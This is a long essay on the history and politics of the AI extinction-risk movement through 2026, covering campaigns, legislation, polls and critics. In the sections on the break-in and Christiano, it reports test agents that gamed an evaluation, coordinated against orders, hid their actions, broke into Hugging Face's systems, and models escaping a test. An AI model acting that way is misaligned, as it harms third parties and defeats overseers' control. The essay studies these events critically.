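Yudkowsky refused to sign the March 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. People laughed when a Fox News reporter read out his prediction at a White House briefing that week.

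In 2006 Hibbard had accused Yudkowsky of contempt for any regulation, and had himself proposed a broad public movement and treaties like those on nuclear weapons. In 2023 Yudkowsky asked for a treaty stricter than anything Hibbard had suggested. He still believed, as he had said in 2001, that a ban would let whichever group ignored it build the first AI, so he wanted no exceptions and was willing to use force.

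Two things had changed. In the early days he expected a small team with ordinary computers to build the first superintelligence, and no inspector could have found such a team. But the leading models of 2023 needed thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. He had also lost hope that anyone would work out in time how to build a safe superintelligence, and without that knowledge, building one first would not help.

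He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI performs well, but don't design its workings and can't read them. They expect the AI to have goals, but probably not the intended ones. Soares said in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that almost all the possibilities are bad because "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". He and Yudkowsky also think that no switch could stop such an AI once it had access to the internet or to people it could persuade to help.

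This is still the paperclip argument, but in this version the wrong goal comes from ordinary training, so nobody has to choose a stupid one. The weak point is the step from "not exactly the intended goals" to goals that leave no room for people. Current models cheat, but they have also learned a great deal about what people care about, and nobody knows how much of that would remain in a far more capable system.

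The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Exame describes it as a record of two men giving up on a technical solution, and Soares told the magazine in August 2026 that most safety research only struggles to get back to the starting point.

### Campaigners, influencers and a firebomb

By then some organisations existed solely to persuade politicians. One of them, the British group ControlAI, advertised to the public and wrote to members of parliament without an introduction. In February, Alfour (2026) reported in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that ControlAI had briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them had backed its campaign for binding rules on superintelligence. Alfour works for ControlAI, and a politician risks little by signing a statement. Still, the lawmakers were willing to hear about extinction, although other people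 had advised the group to talk about current problems instead.

Demonstrations drew fewer people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly earnest men with signs that needed explanation. On 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the protest group PauseAI, which immediately condemned the attack.

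Critics used the attack against the whole movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the language of "doomers", and that David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published in the hostile newsletter The Dossier, argued that anyone who thinks AI will kill everybody, and who judges actions only by their results, has no good reason to stop at petitions. This is a real difficulty for a strict utilitarian, but not for most people in the movement, who also have the practical objection that firebombing one company's chief executive would not stop anyone from building AI and would discredit the people asking for a treaty.

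### The break-in and the resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. The agents looked for ways to cheat, divided the work among themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to help find out how the test worked. They were supposed to have no contact with each other, but METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that their supervisors had forbidden it. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also got out of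 a test and into real computers. The two companies' announcements came about a week apart.

People disagreed about how much this proved. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compared such tests to crashing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then concluding that cars are unsafe. The comparison fits tests that deliberately remove a model's safeguards. But unlike crash-test cars, these agents damaged someone else's property outside the test, without the testers' knowledge.

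On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI had perhaps not grasped the danger, while Anthropic understood it and believed nobody else would act responsibly. He insisted this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he was still hopeful about cooperation between companies, because the break-in had been a "warning shot". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

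Resignations of this kind had happened before, but this one drew a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic and was not resigning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

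Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained why this shocked people so much. Inside a laboratory, 10% can mean that nobody has any idea, but to everyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that there is a 10% chance of disaster with the company's next generation of aircraft. Hinton had already said 10% to 20%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going really badly. Sara Hooker, a former Google DeepMind researcher who runs an AI company, asked where the 10% came from. Hubinger did not explain this in his post, and Bostrom had not given a calculation for his 25% in 2002 either.

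Many people suspected this was an advertisement, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Hubinger's history is the best evidence against that. He had worked at MIRI, and in the summer of 2022 he told a group in Berkeley that an AI which believed it could kill people would probably do it. Hardly anyone noticed the remark, and he had nothing to sell at the time.

### Whether the arguments or the machines persuaded people

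A *Washington Post* report on the movement's influence, which La Nación carried in Spanish as *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026), set Hubinger's warnings from 2022 and 2026 side by side. The comparison is rough, but he made nearly the same claim both times, so the argument can't explain why tens of millions of people read it the second time. His job and the technology had both changed. In the weeks around his 2026 post, AI agents broke into companies, and OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

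Several experts said they had changed their minds because of what AI systems had become able to do. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, used to argue for focusing on AI's immediate harms because the field might never produce anything powerful enough to threaten civilisation. He told the *Post* that reasoning models, and then working agents, had made him less confident of this, though he still finds the argument for extinction too big a leap. Nathan Lambert, until recently at the Allen Institute for AI, had not believed Amodei's prediction that AI would take over programming, but he no longer writes code himself. He credited the movement with foresight but warned that being right about the technology for ten years doesn't make the more speculative predictions true.

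Paul Christiano is the most telling case because he had known all the arguments for years. He co-wrote the cleaning-robot paper, helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's preferences, and had long expected AI to improve gradually and turn out safe. On 9 September he joined OpenAI's board. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

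He gave his reasons in three public lectures, introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He argued that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that when developers punish cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take full control, which are large differences. He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can.

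The same thing happened in the White House. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, wrote that officials had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security. Their tone changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to break into computers, in April 2026. The title of a post on an effective altruism forum, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, suggests that even people who had long accepted the case for AI risk needed an event to feel it.

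Without the arguments about extinction, the break-in would probably have been a story about computer crime. People who had read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, including some in Congress, saw it differently. Zvi, a sympathetic blogger, says in the weekly digest *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had already convinced Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the progressives in the House. Casar was calling for a hearing within weeks of the attack, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. On 3 September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced their plan to ban superintelligence, five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it.

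Soares used to struggle to get appointments with lawmakers. Zvi reports that when Soares went to Washington after the resignation to meet one representative, at least six came through the room and asked how much time was left. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn, an observer heard senators work out why self-improvement is dangerous. They reasoned that if people don't fully understand today's models and let them build their successors, which then build the next generation, nobody will know what goals the last models have. Good had made part of this argument in 1958, and Minsky made the rest in 1984.

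Funding also helped spread the arguments. By the *Post*'s account, a small group of rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years on university posts, fellowships and nonprofits, which supplied staff to companies and governments. The AI safety training programme that Hubinger addressed in 2022 received over $15 million from the largest of these donors in 2025. But donors had been paying for briefings and salaries for years before tens of millions of people took an interest, so funding alone probably doesn't explain that interest.

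### What the public thought

Within days, from 13 to 15 September, the firm Public First asked 2,064 Americans for *Politico* whether AI might destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certainly would, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. Supporters of both parties answered similarly. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

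These answers do not mean that most Americans had accepted Yudkowsky's argument. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. It is also implausible that 17% of people were nearly certain the world would end but carried on with their lives as usual. Some were probably expressing dislike, as Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies.

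Most Americans wanted AI to slow down, and far fewer wanted it to stop. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few wanted to end development altogether, because most thought the country had to keep ahead of China and hoped for medical discoveries. By October, 64% in an Associated Press-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

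In September, public attention to AI changed more than public opinion of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share calling its effect on society negative rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September. But the Democratic pollster David Shor, quoted by Zvi, found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

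### Congress and the president

On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking companies to slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him. Two days later President Donald Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would ruin them. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes posts in which he compared the warnings to those about climate change and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

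Vance had the same suspicion, and others went further. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused the companies of trying to form a cartel by seeking rules that smaller firms could not afford to follow. That is a reasonable worry about particular rules, and Ng had raised it in 2023. But it is not evidence about whether the danger exists, since a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true.

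The opposition crossed party lines. On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, union leaders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the scheduled speakers. They had different reasons for taking part, including jobs and religion. The institute had brought a few dozen specialists to Puerto Rico in 2015, and its coalition now extended far beyond them.

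Sanders and Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written rules, and have the government seek a ban in other countries. People who broke the law would face prison terms that Sanders's office compared to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". Casar compared racing China to racing a car towards a cliff, where the winner goes over the edge first, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

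The ban's definition of superintelligence is a difficulty because it is broader than Bostrom's. He meant a mind that far surpasses the best people in nearly every field. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which the best models of 2026 arguably did already. The bill as presented on the 23rd refers to systems that exceed people across most domains, a higher bar than the summary's but still lower than Bostrom's. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that favours regulation, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban.

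Trump had used the word the day before at the United Nations, where he promised to encourage superintelligence and not rein it in. He also wanted official documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* remarks that he seemed not to know the word already had its own meaning. The title of Bostrom's book was becoming the government's name for all AI in the same week that two members of Congress tried to ban superintelligence in the original sense.

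More modest bills had a better chance. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced on 23 July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill introduced that day would require companies to be able to switch their systems off. But in mid-September Saxena (2026) reported, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the bills in the year's AI package had reached a vote of the full House.

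The president then partly changed his position. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had bad elements that needed careful management, but also that he opposed any form of robust regulation, Bloomberg reported. He never explained the change. Public opinion may have contributed, as 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the October poll.

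By 4 December Congress had three serious bills before it, none of which had become law. Each would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* that one would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect write the administration's existing practice into law. The president's task force had given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

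## How historians, critics and participants explain the community's influence

Several years before Congress took up these ideas, scholars and journalists began asking where they came from. Most think transhumanists had an unusually large influence on the subject. They disagree about whether that discredits the fear of AI, and one of the fiercest critics is a former member of the movement.

### Three waves of research

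Beard and Torres wrote the broadest history, which uses novels, scientists' warnings and the field's own papers to trace the idea of human extinction from the early nineteenth century to 2020. They found a catastrophe caused by machines in an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. After 1945, physicists and biologists warned the public about nuclear war and pesticides. But Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk to Bostrom's 2002 paper, because earlier writers had mostly dealt with one danger at a time and had worried about people dying rather than the loss of humanity's potential, which was Bostrom's concern.

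Beard and Torres sort the research since then into three waves by its definitions, values, categories and methods. The transhumanists came first. After 2009, effective altruists took up the subject and introduced longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should be a leading moral concern. More recently, researchers from fields such as disaster studies and environmental science have studied how whole global systems fail and shown less interest in ethics.

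This history also explains why people who longed for new technology came to study its dangers. A technique for editing genes might stop ageing, but it might also help somebody make a deadly germ, so anyone counting on the cure also had to consider that danger. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom compared the losses from delay with those from extinction. He estimated that the cluster of galaxies around ours could support 10³⁸ simulated human lives a century, so any delay in settling it would forgo a vast number of lives. But if the opportunity lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses only a billionth of it, while one extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth on average, as much as a delay of ten million years. A utilitarian should therefore care far more about safety than about speed.

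The division into three waves simplifies what happened. Beard and Torres say that the waves were not separate groups and that many scholars moved between them without changing their views much. The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000, but they date it to 2005, which makes it look like a result of Bostrom's paper. Yudkowsky had published a book on Friendly AI before that paper appeared.

### The politics of a posthuman future

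Apolline Taillandier, who studies political thought, treated the same hopes as a kind of politics. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) takes its title from the essay that made Yudkowsky known to the Extropians. She examined mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and found three ideas of how people would reach a posthuman future. Some writers relied on individuals who were free to remake themselves without limit. Others trusted the market to organise knowledge that no planner could gather. A third group added up everybody's interests over the very long term, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*. Taillandier saw all three as attempts to rethink liberalism after the Second World War.

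Taillandier's reading helps explain why people who wanted the same future could quarrel about AI. A libertarian who trusts the market will see little need for control, while someone adding up the interests of 10³⁸ people may accept a great deal of it to avoid losing them all. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, she compares libertarian and liberal visions with a conservative one, whose supporters mainly want to preserve intelligence and civilisation. She does not address whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Her sources are mostly American, so they are a better guide to the Extropians than to Bostrom's circle in Oxford.

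### Eugenics and TESCREAL

The best-known attack comes from Émile Torres, the co-author of the history, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In 2023 they coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres was editing an article series called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century" at the time, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The journal *First Monday* published their paper in April 2024.

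Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies were trying to build AGI. According to DAIR's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they concluded that the goal grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which aimed to breed better people. They add that engineers can properly test a system built for a definite task but not one meant to do everything. They think talk of safety and the good of humanity lets companies avoid answering for the harm they already do. Time reports that Gebru's institute also studies that harm, including the industry's dependence on badly paid workers.

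The link with eugenics is real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper mentions the possibility that less talented people will have more children, though he thought other developments would make this irrelevant long before it mattered. His racist email of 1996 also supports the charge that such attitudes existed on the list. But most transhumanists wanted people to choose enhancements for themselves, while the worst crimes of eugenics were committed by governments that sterilised people by force. The acronym also covers people with opposite aims. Altman is building what Yudkowsky wants governments to ban, and their shared intellectual origins can't explain why they disagree.

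The strongest reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Some people who had this idea were also not transhumanists. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* begins its history with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. He warned in 1960 that as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe of their dominance came nearer. Minsky's argument about badly stated goals doesn't depend on a desire for immortality either.

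Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* explains the fear differently, as the latest in a series of popular predictions that technology will destroy civilisation. The series began after the First World War and later included nuclear war, overpopulation and climate change. The article accepts that readers should judge each prediction by its own reasoning. That is sensible, because the record of past predictions is a weak guide to extinction, since nobody would be left to look back on a correct one.

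The origins of a claim matter when readers are asked to take it on trust. Anyone can check the argument that a clever machine may have a bad goal, but Bostrom's 25% figure was a judgement, so his readers had reason to ask what sort of people he had been talking to.

### Whether safety was a disguise

In *Effective Altruism*, a draft chapter of her doctoral research based on the movement's own publications, Gleiberman (2023) calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She relies most on a 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes, the sociologist whom Hibbard later wanted at the Singularity Summit. Hughes advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly shared. Gleiberman thinks transhumanists then presented their programme as a way to save lives and prevent disasters while still promoting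 the same technologies. She calls this inoculation, which means admitting a weakness early so that critics can do less damage with it later.

She has good evidence that the reasoning of effective altruism is older than the movement. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that the singularity was the most effective way it knew to do the most good for the most people with a given sum of money. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research on ageing, wrote in 2006 that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young. He concluded that helping to cure ageing would save more lives than anything else.

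The evidence for a disguise is weaker. Yudkowsky started writing about Friendly AI in 2000, two years before Hughes gave his advice, and his worries eventually made him give up the project he cared about most. GiveWell's founders looked for charities that helped the poor and refused for years to recommend the institute. Gleiberman's theory is also very hard to test, because it treats transhumanists' praise for AI as their real aim and their warnings as a way to hide it. Her account fits the institute in 2004, when it warned about superintelligence while planning to build it, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's demand for a ban that governments would enforce by airstrike.

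### Becker's book and Ćirković's reply

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, criticizes the whole outlook in *More Everything Forever* (April 2025). He argues that Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence and space empires are mostly bad science and give billionaires an excuse to treat every problem as one that more technology will solve.

Milan Ćirković, the astronomer who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, answered Becker in a review, *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026). He calls Becker's book a hostile and ideological pamphlet with three main targets: the study of existential risk, the role of technology in society, and the settlement of space. He is prepared to treat the last two as more or less optional, but he argues that nobody can have any future, Becker's or his own, unless people manage the risks of extinction. This is true, and it fairly answers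 anyone who thinks the whole subject silly. It doesn't show that Ćirković's colleagues have chosen the right risks or know how to manage them.

Ćirković's view of AI is closer to Becker's than to Yudkowsky's. He calls the claim that AI will exterminate people "unsupported nonsense", because new forms of life do not have to replace old ones. For example, bacteria survived the appearance of more complex cells, and birds flourished alongside mammals. These cases show that extinction is not inevitable, but people have wiped out many species, usually without meaning to, by taking their land, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared.

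### How the field makes its knowledge

Ahmed and colleagues, whose work Tech Policy Press draws on, traced the origins of the community's main ideas and then looked at how it sustains them. In a 2024 study, they treated AI safety as an "epistemic culture", a group with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, and examined four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, take advice from 80,000 Hours, find a job at an AI company, and post research on forums that the next student will read. Ahmed and colleagues thought people needed to understand this cycle to judge the claims it produces.

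Ahmed and colleagues also described how funding helped the community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to effective altruism and AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, but the community carried on. The study's main limit is that it covers a single community and deliberately leaves out its rivals. Physicists also train their own students and read one another's papers, so without a comparison a reader can't tell how unusual AI safety is in these respects.

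One rival is AI ethics, whose researchers study the harm AI does now, such as treating some groups unfairly. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% matched only ethics terms, and 9.5% matched both. They then linked coauthors in a network.

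They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field, and concluded that a few authors held the two fields together. To see how much of this could be chance, they kept the network as it was and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among its members:

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
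| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety and ethics authors within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The last row shows a real gap between the fields. The first two rows hardly change when the labels are random, so most of the dependence on a few authors comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with the quarrel between safety and ethics. The two groups are separate, but less so than the 83.1% figure suggests, because 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

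Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, company reports and forums, where safety researchers publish much of their work. They also covered only papers from 2020 onward, so they can't show whether the split goes back to the mailing lists.

A 2026 genealogy of AI safety research lists 323 events since 2005, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, and sorts them into 18 lines of research. Philosophy and strategy account for 67% of the events up to 2013 but only 6% of those since 2024, while technical work has risen to about 60%. These percentages are very rough, because the 67% is based on only nine events and the compiler searched the recent years much more thoroughly. The genealogy does not cover SL4 or the early Singularity Institute.

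The early community seems to have handed on its questions and its recruits far more successfully than its methods. Work on the mathematics of ideal agents, which Yudkowsky's institute favoured, has almost disappeared from the list. Papers on training models with people's preferences rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method became ordinary engineering. Those counts come from keyword searches, which include some irrelevant papers and miss others, but the difference is too large for such errors to explain.

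### Working outside universities

Many of those recruits never worked in a university. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, argues that this made the field somewhat less rigorous. Funders and researchers often live in the same few cities, and sometimes in the same houses, so they can mistake a shared opinion for an established fact. Since January 2024 a single donor, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI. It also pays for most of Transformer, which makes the criticism more credible, since the magazine had little to gain by making it.

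Language researchers have complained that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering methods they could have read about. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now in Montreal, reported the reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing at the usual conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy.

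The most serious warning comes from critics who compare research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its makers, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers badly wanted their animals to talk, and they read too much into what the animals did. The critics take scheming seriously, but they point out that most papers reporting it come from a small group of friends who already expected to find it. This is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the experiments. The warning applies less to the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody had to interpret a transcript to see that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers.

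The researchers' main defence is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Another problem with peer review in computer science is that some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT do their reviews.

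The early history supports both sides. A good referee would probably have asked Yudkowsky for a better source than the tank story. A referee would also have been independent, whereas Yudkowsky owned the mailing list on which he argued with Loosemore. But universities had shown little interest in the subject, so until about 2014 the alternative to research outside them was mostly no research at all. Even the AAAI panel, which did consider the subject, gave hardly any reasons for its scepticism.

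### Whether the warnings sped up AI

The more damaging charge is that the community helped start the companies it now fears. Torres (2026), who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, tells journalists in *The Media Is Failing Us* that the movement helped launch the race to superintelligence. Transformer says more specifically that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

The evidence about Anthropic is similar. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* profile of Amodei from that November. One night in 2007, Amodei told a friend visiting him at Princeton about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and said machines might surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. By Torres's account of the profile, Yudkowsky's writing also shaped Amodei's worldview. Torres is not impartial, having worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's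 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, before turning against these ideas. Torres is now setting up an institute to oppose them. But the facts about Amodei come from the newspaper, and they fit what Altman and the founders of DeepMind have said about themselves.

The community clearly influenced people who started three of the leading companies, but it is much harder to say how much this sped up the development of superintelligence. Hinton, LeCun and others revived neural networks without help from the mailing lists, and researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Google already had the chips, the money and a commercial reason to use that design. OpenAI and Anthropic probably made the race start sooner and run faster, perhaps by a few years, but there is no way to test this.

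It is also unclear how much of the influence came from warnings. Kurzweil, whose book excited Amodei in 2007, was an optimist. The same few writers taught readers that superintelligence was possible, that it would be worth more than anything else, and that it might kill them. The people who founded companies seem to have believed all of this and concluded that they should build it first.

The charge that the community brought extinction closer is most damaging if the danger is real. Critics who think superintelligence is a fantasy can't make that charge, though they can still blame the community for wasted money and for the harm AI does now.

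### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026 four veterans of the Extropians list met online to debate these questions without a moderator. Max More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken part in Hanson's discussion of 1998. Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer and designer, organised the event through her Human+ AI Project. The fullest signed account, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), is by a writer who says he belongs to the transhumanist camp. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is more detailed but unsigned, so its wording is less reliable.

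Yudkowsky repeated his 2025 book's argument that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. He now considers Friendly AI a failed project because it depended on a clean design that its makers understood. He and Sandberg each thought he might have invented the paperclip example that Bostrom made famous.

In reply, More argued that doing without AGI is dangerous too, since everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI might cure it. The strength of this argument depends on whether future people count. At de Grey's rate of 100,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 36 million deaths, assuming that AGI would cure ageing at once. In a world of 8 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million deaths on average. Avoiding that risk would therefore justify a delay of just over two years if only people now alive matter, or ten million years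 if Bostrom's future people matter as well.

According to Stellar Moments, More also doubted that many AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to people, would treat them much as a machine with one goal would. His reply addresses the hope that complicated goals will be safe, but not More's point that rival machines might hold one another back, a point Sandberg had made in 1998.

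Sandberg took a middle position. He agreed that nobody could prove a messy system safe, but thought several imperfect safeguards might be enough together, as stacked slices of Swiss cheese cover one another's holes. Yudkowsky did not believe that such layers would hold against something smarter than the people who built them. Vita-More objected to Yudkowsky's certainty. On her project's website, she writes that he treats a possibility as inevitable, and that the paperclip example assumes rigid goals and leaves out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. She wanted people and machines to make concessions to each other.

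Yudkowsky, More and Sandberg disagreed most about what governments should do. Yudkowsky still wanted a ban backed by airstrikes, with the United States and China enforcing it together. He said he would call the ban a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. According to Stellar Moments, More thought that only a worldwide authoritarian government could enforce such a ban, and that such a government would itself threaten human freedom. Sandberg thought the treaty was less far-fetched than it sounded, but he expected AI to need less and less equipment, which would make it harder to police than nuclear weapons.

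Yudkowsky told the others that they disagreed about predictions, not values, and his own hopes support this. He distrusted any superintelligence built from scratch, but had some hope of making humans more intelligent first. He argued that many people start out friendly, and that others can check whether they still are after each improvement. He suggested that a hundred very cautious uploaded people could change one member of the group, watch what happened, and continue from there.
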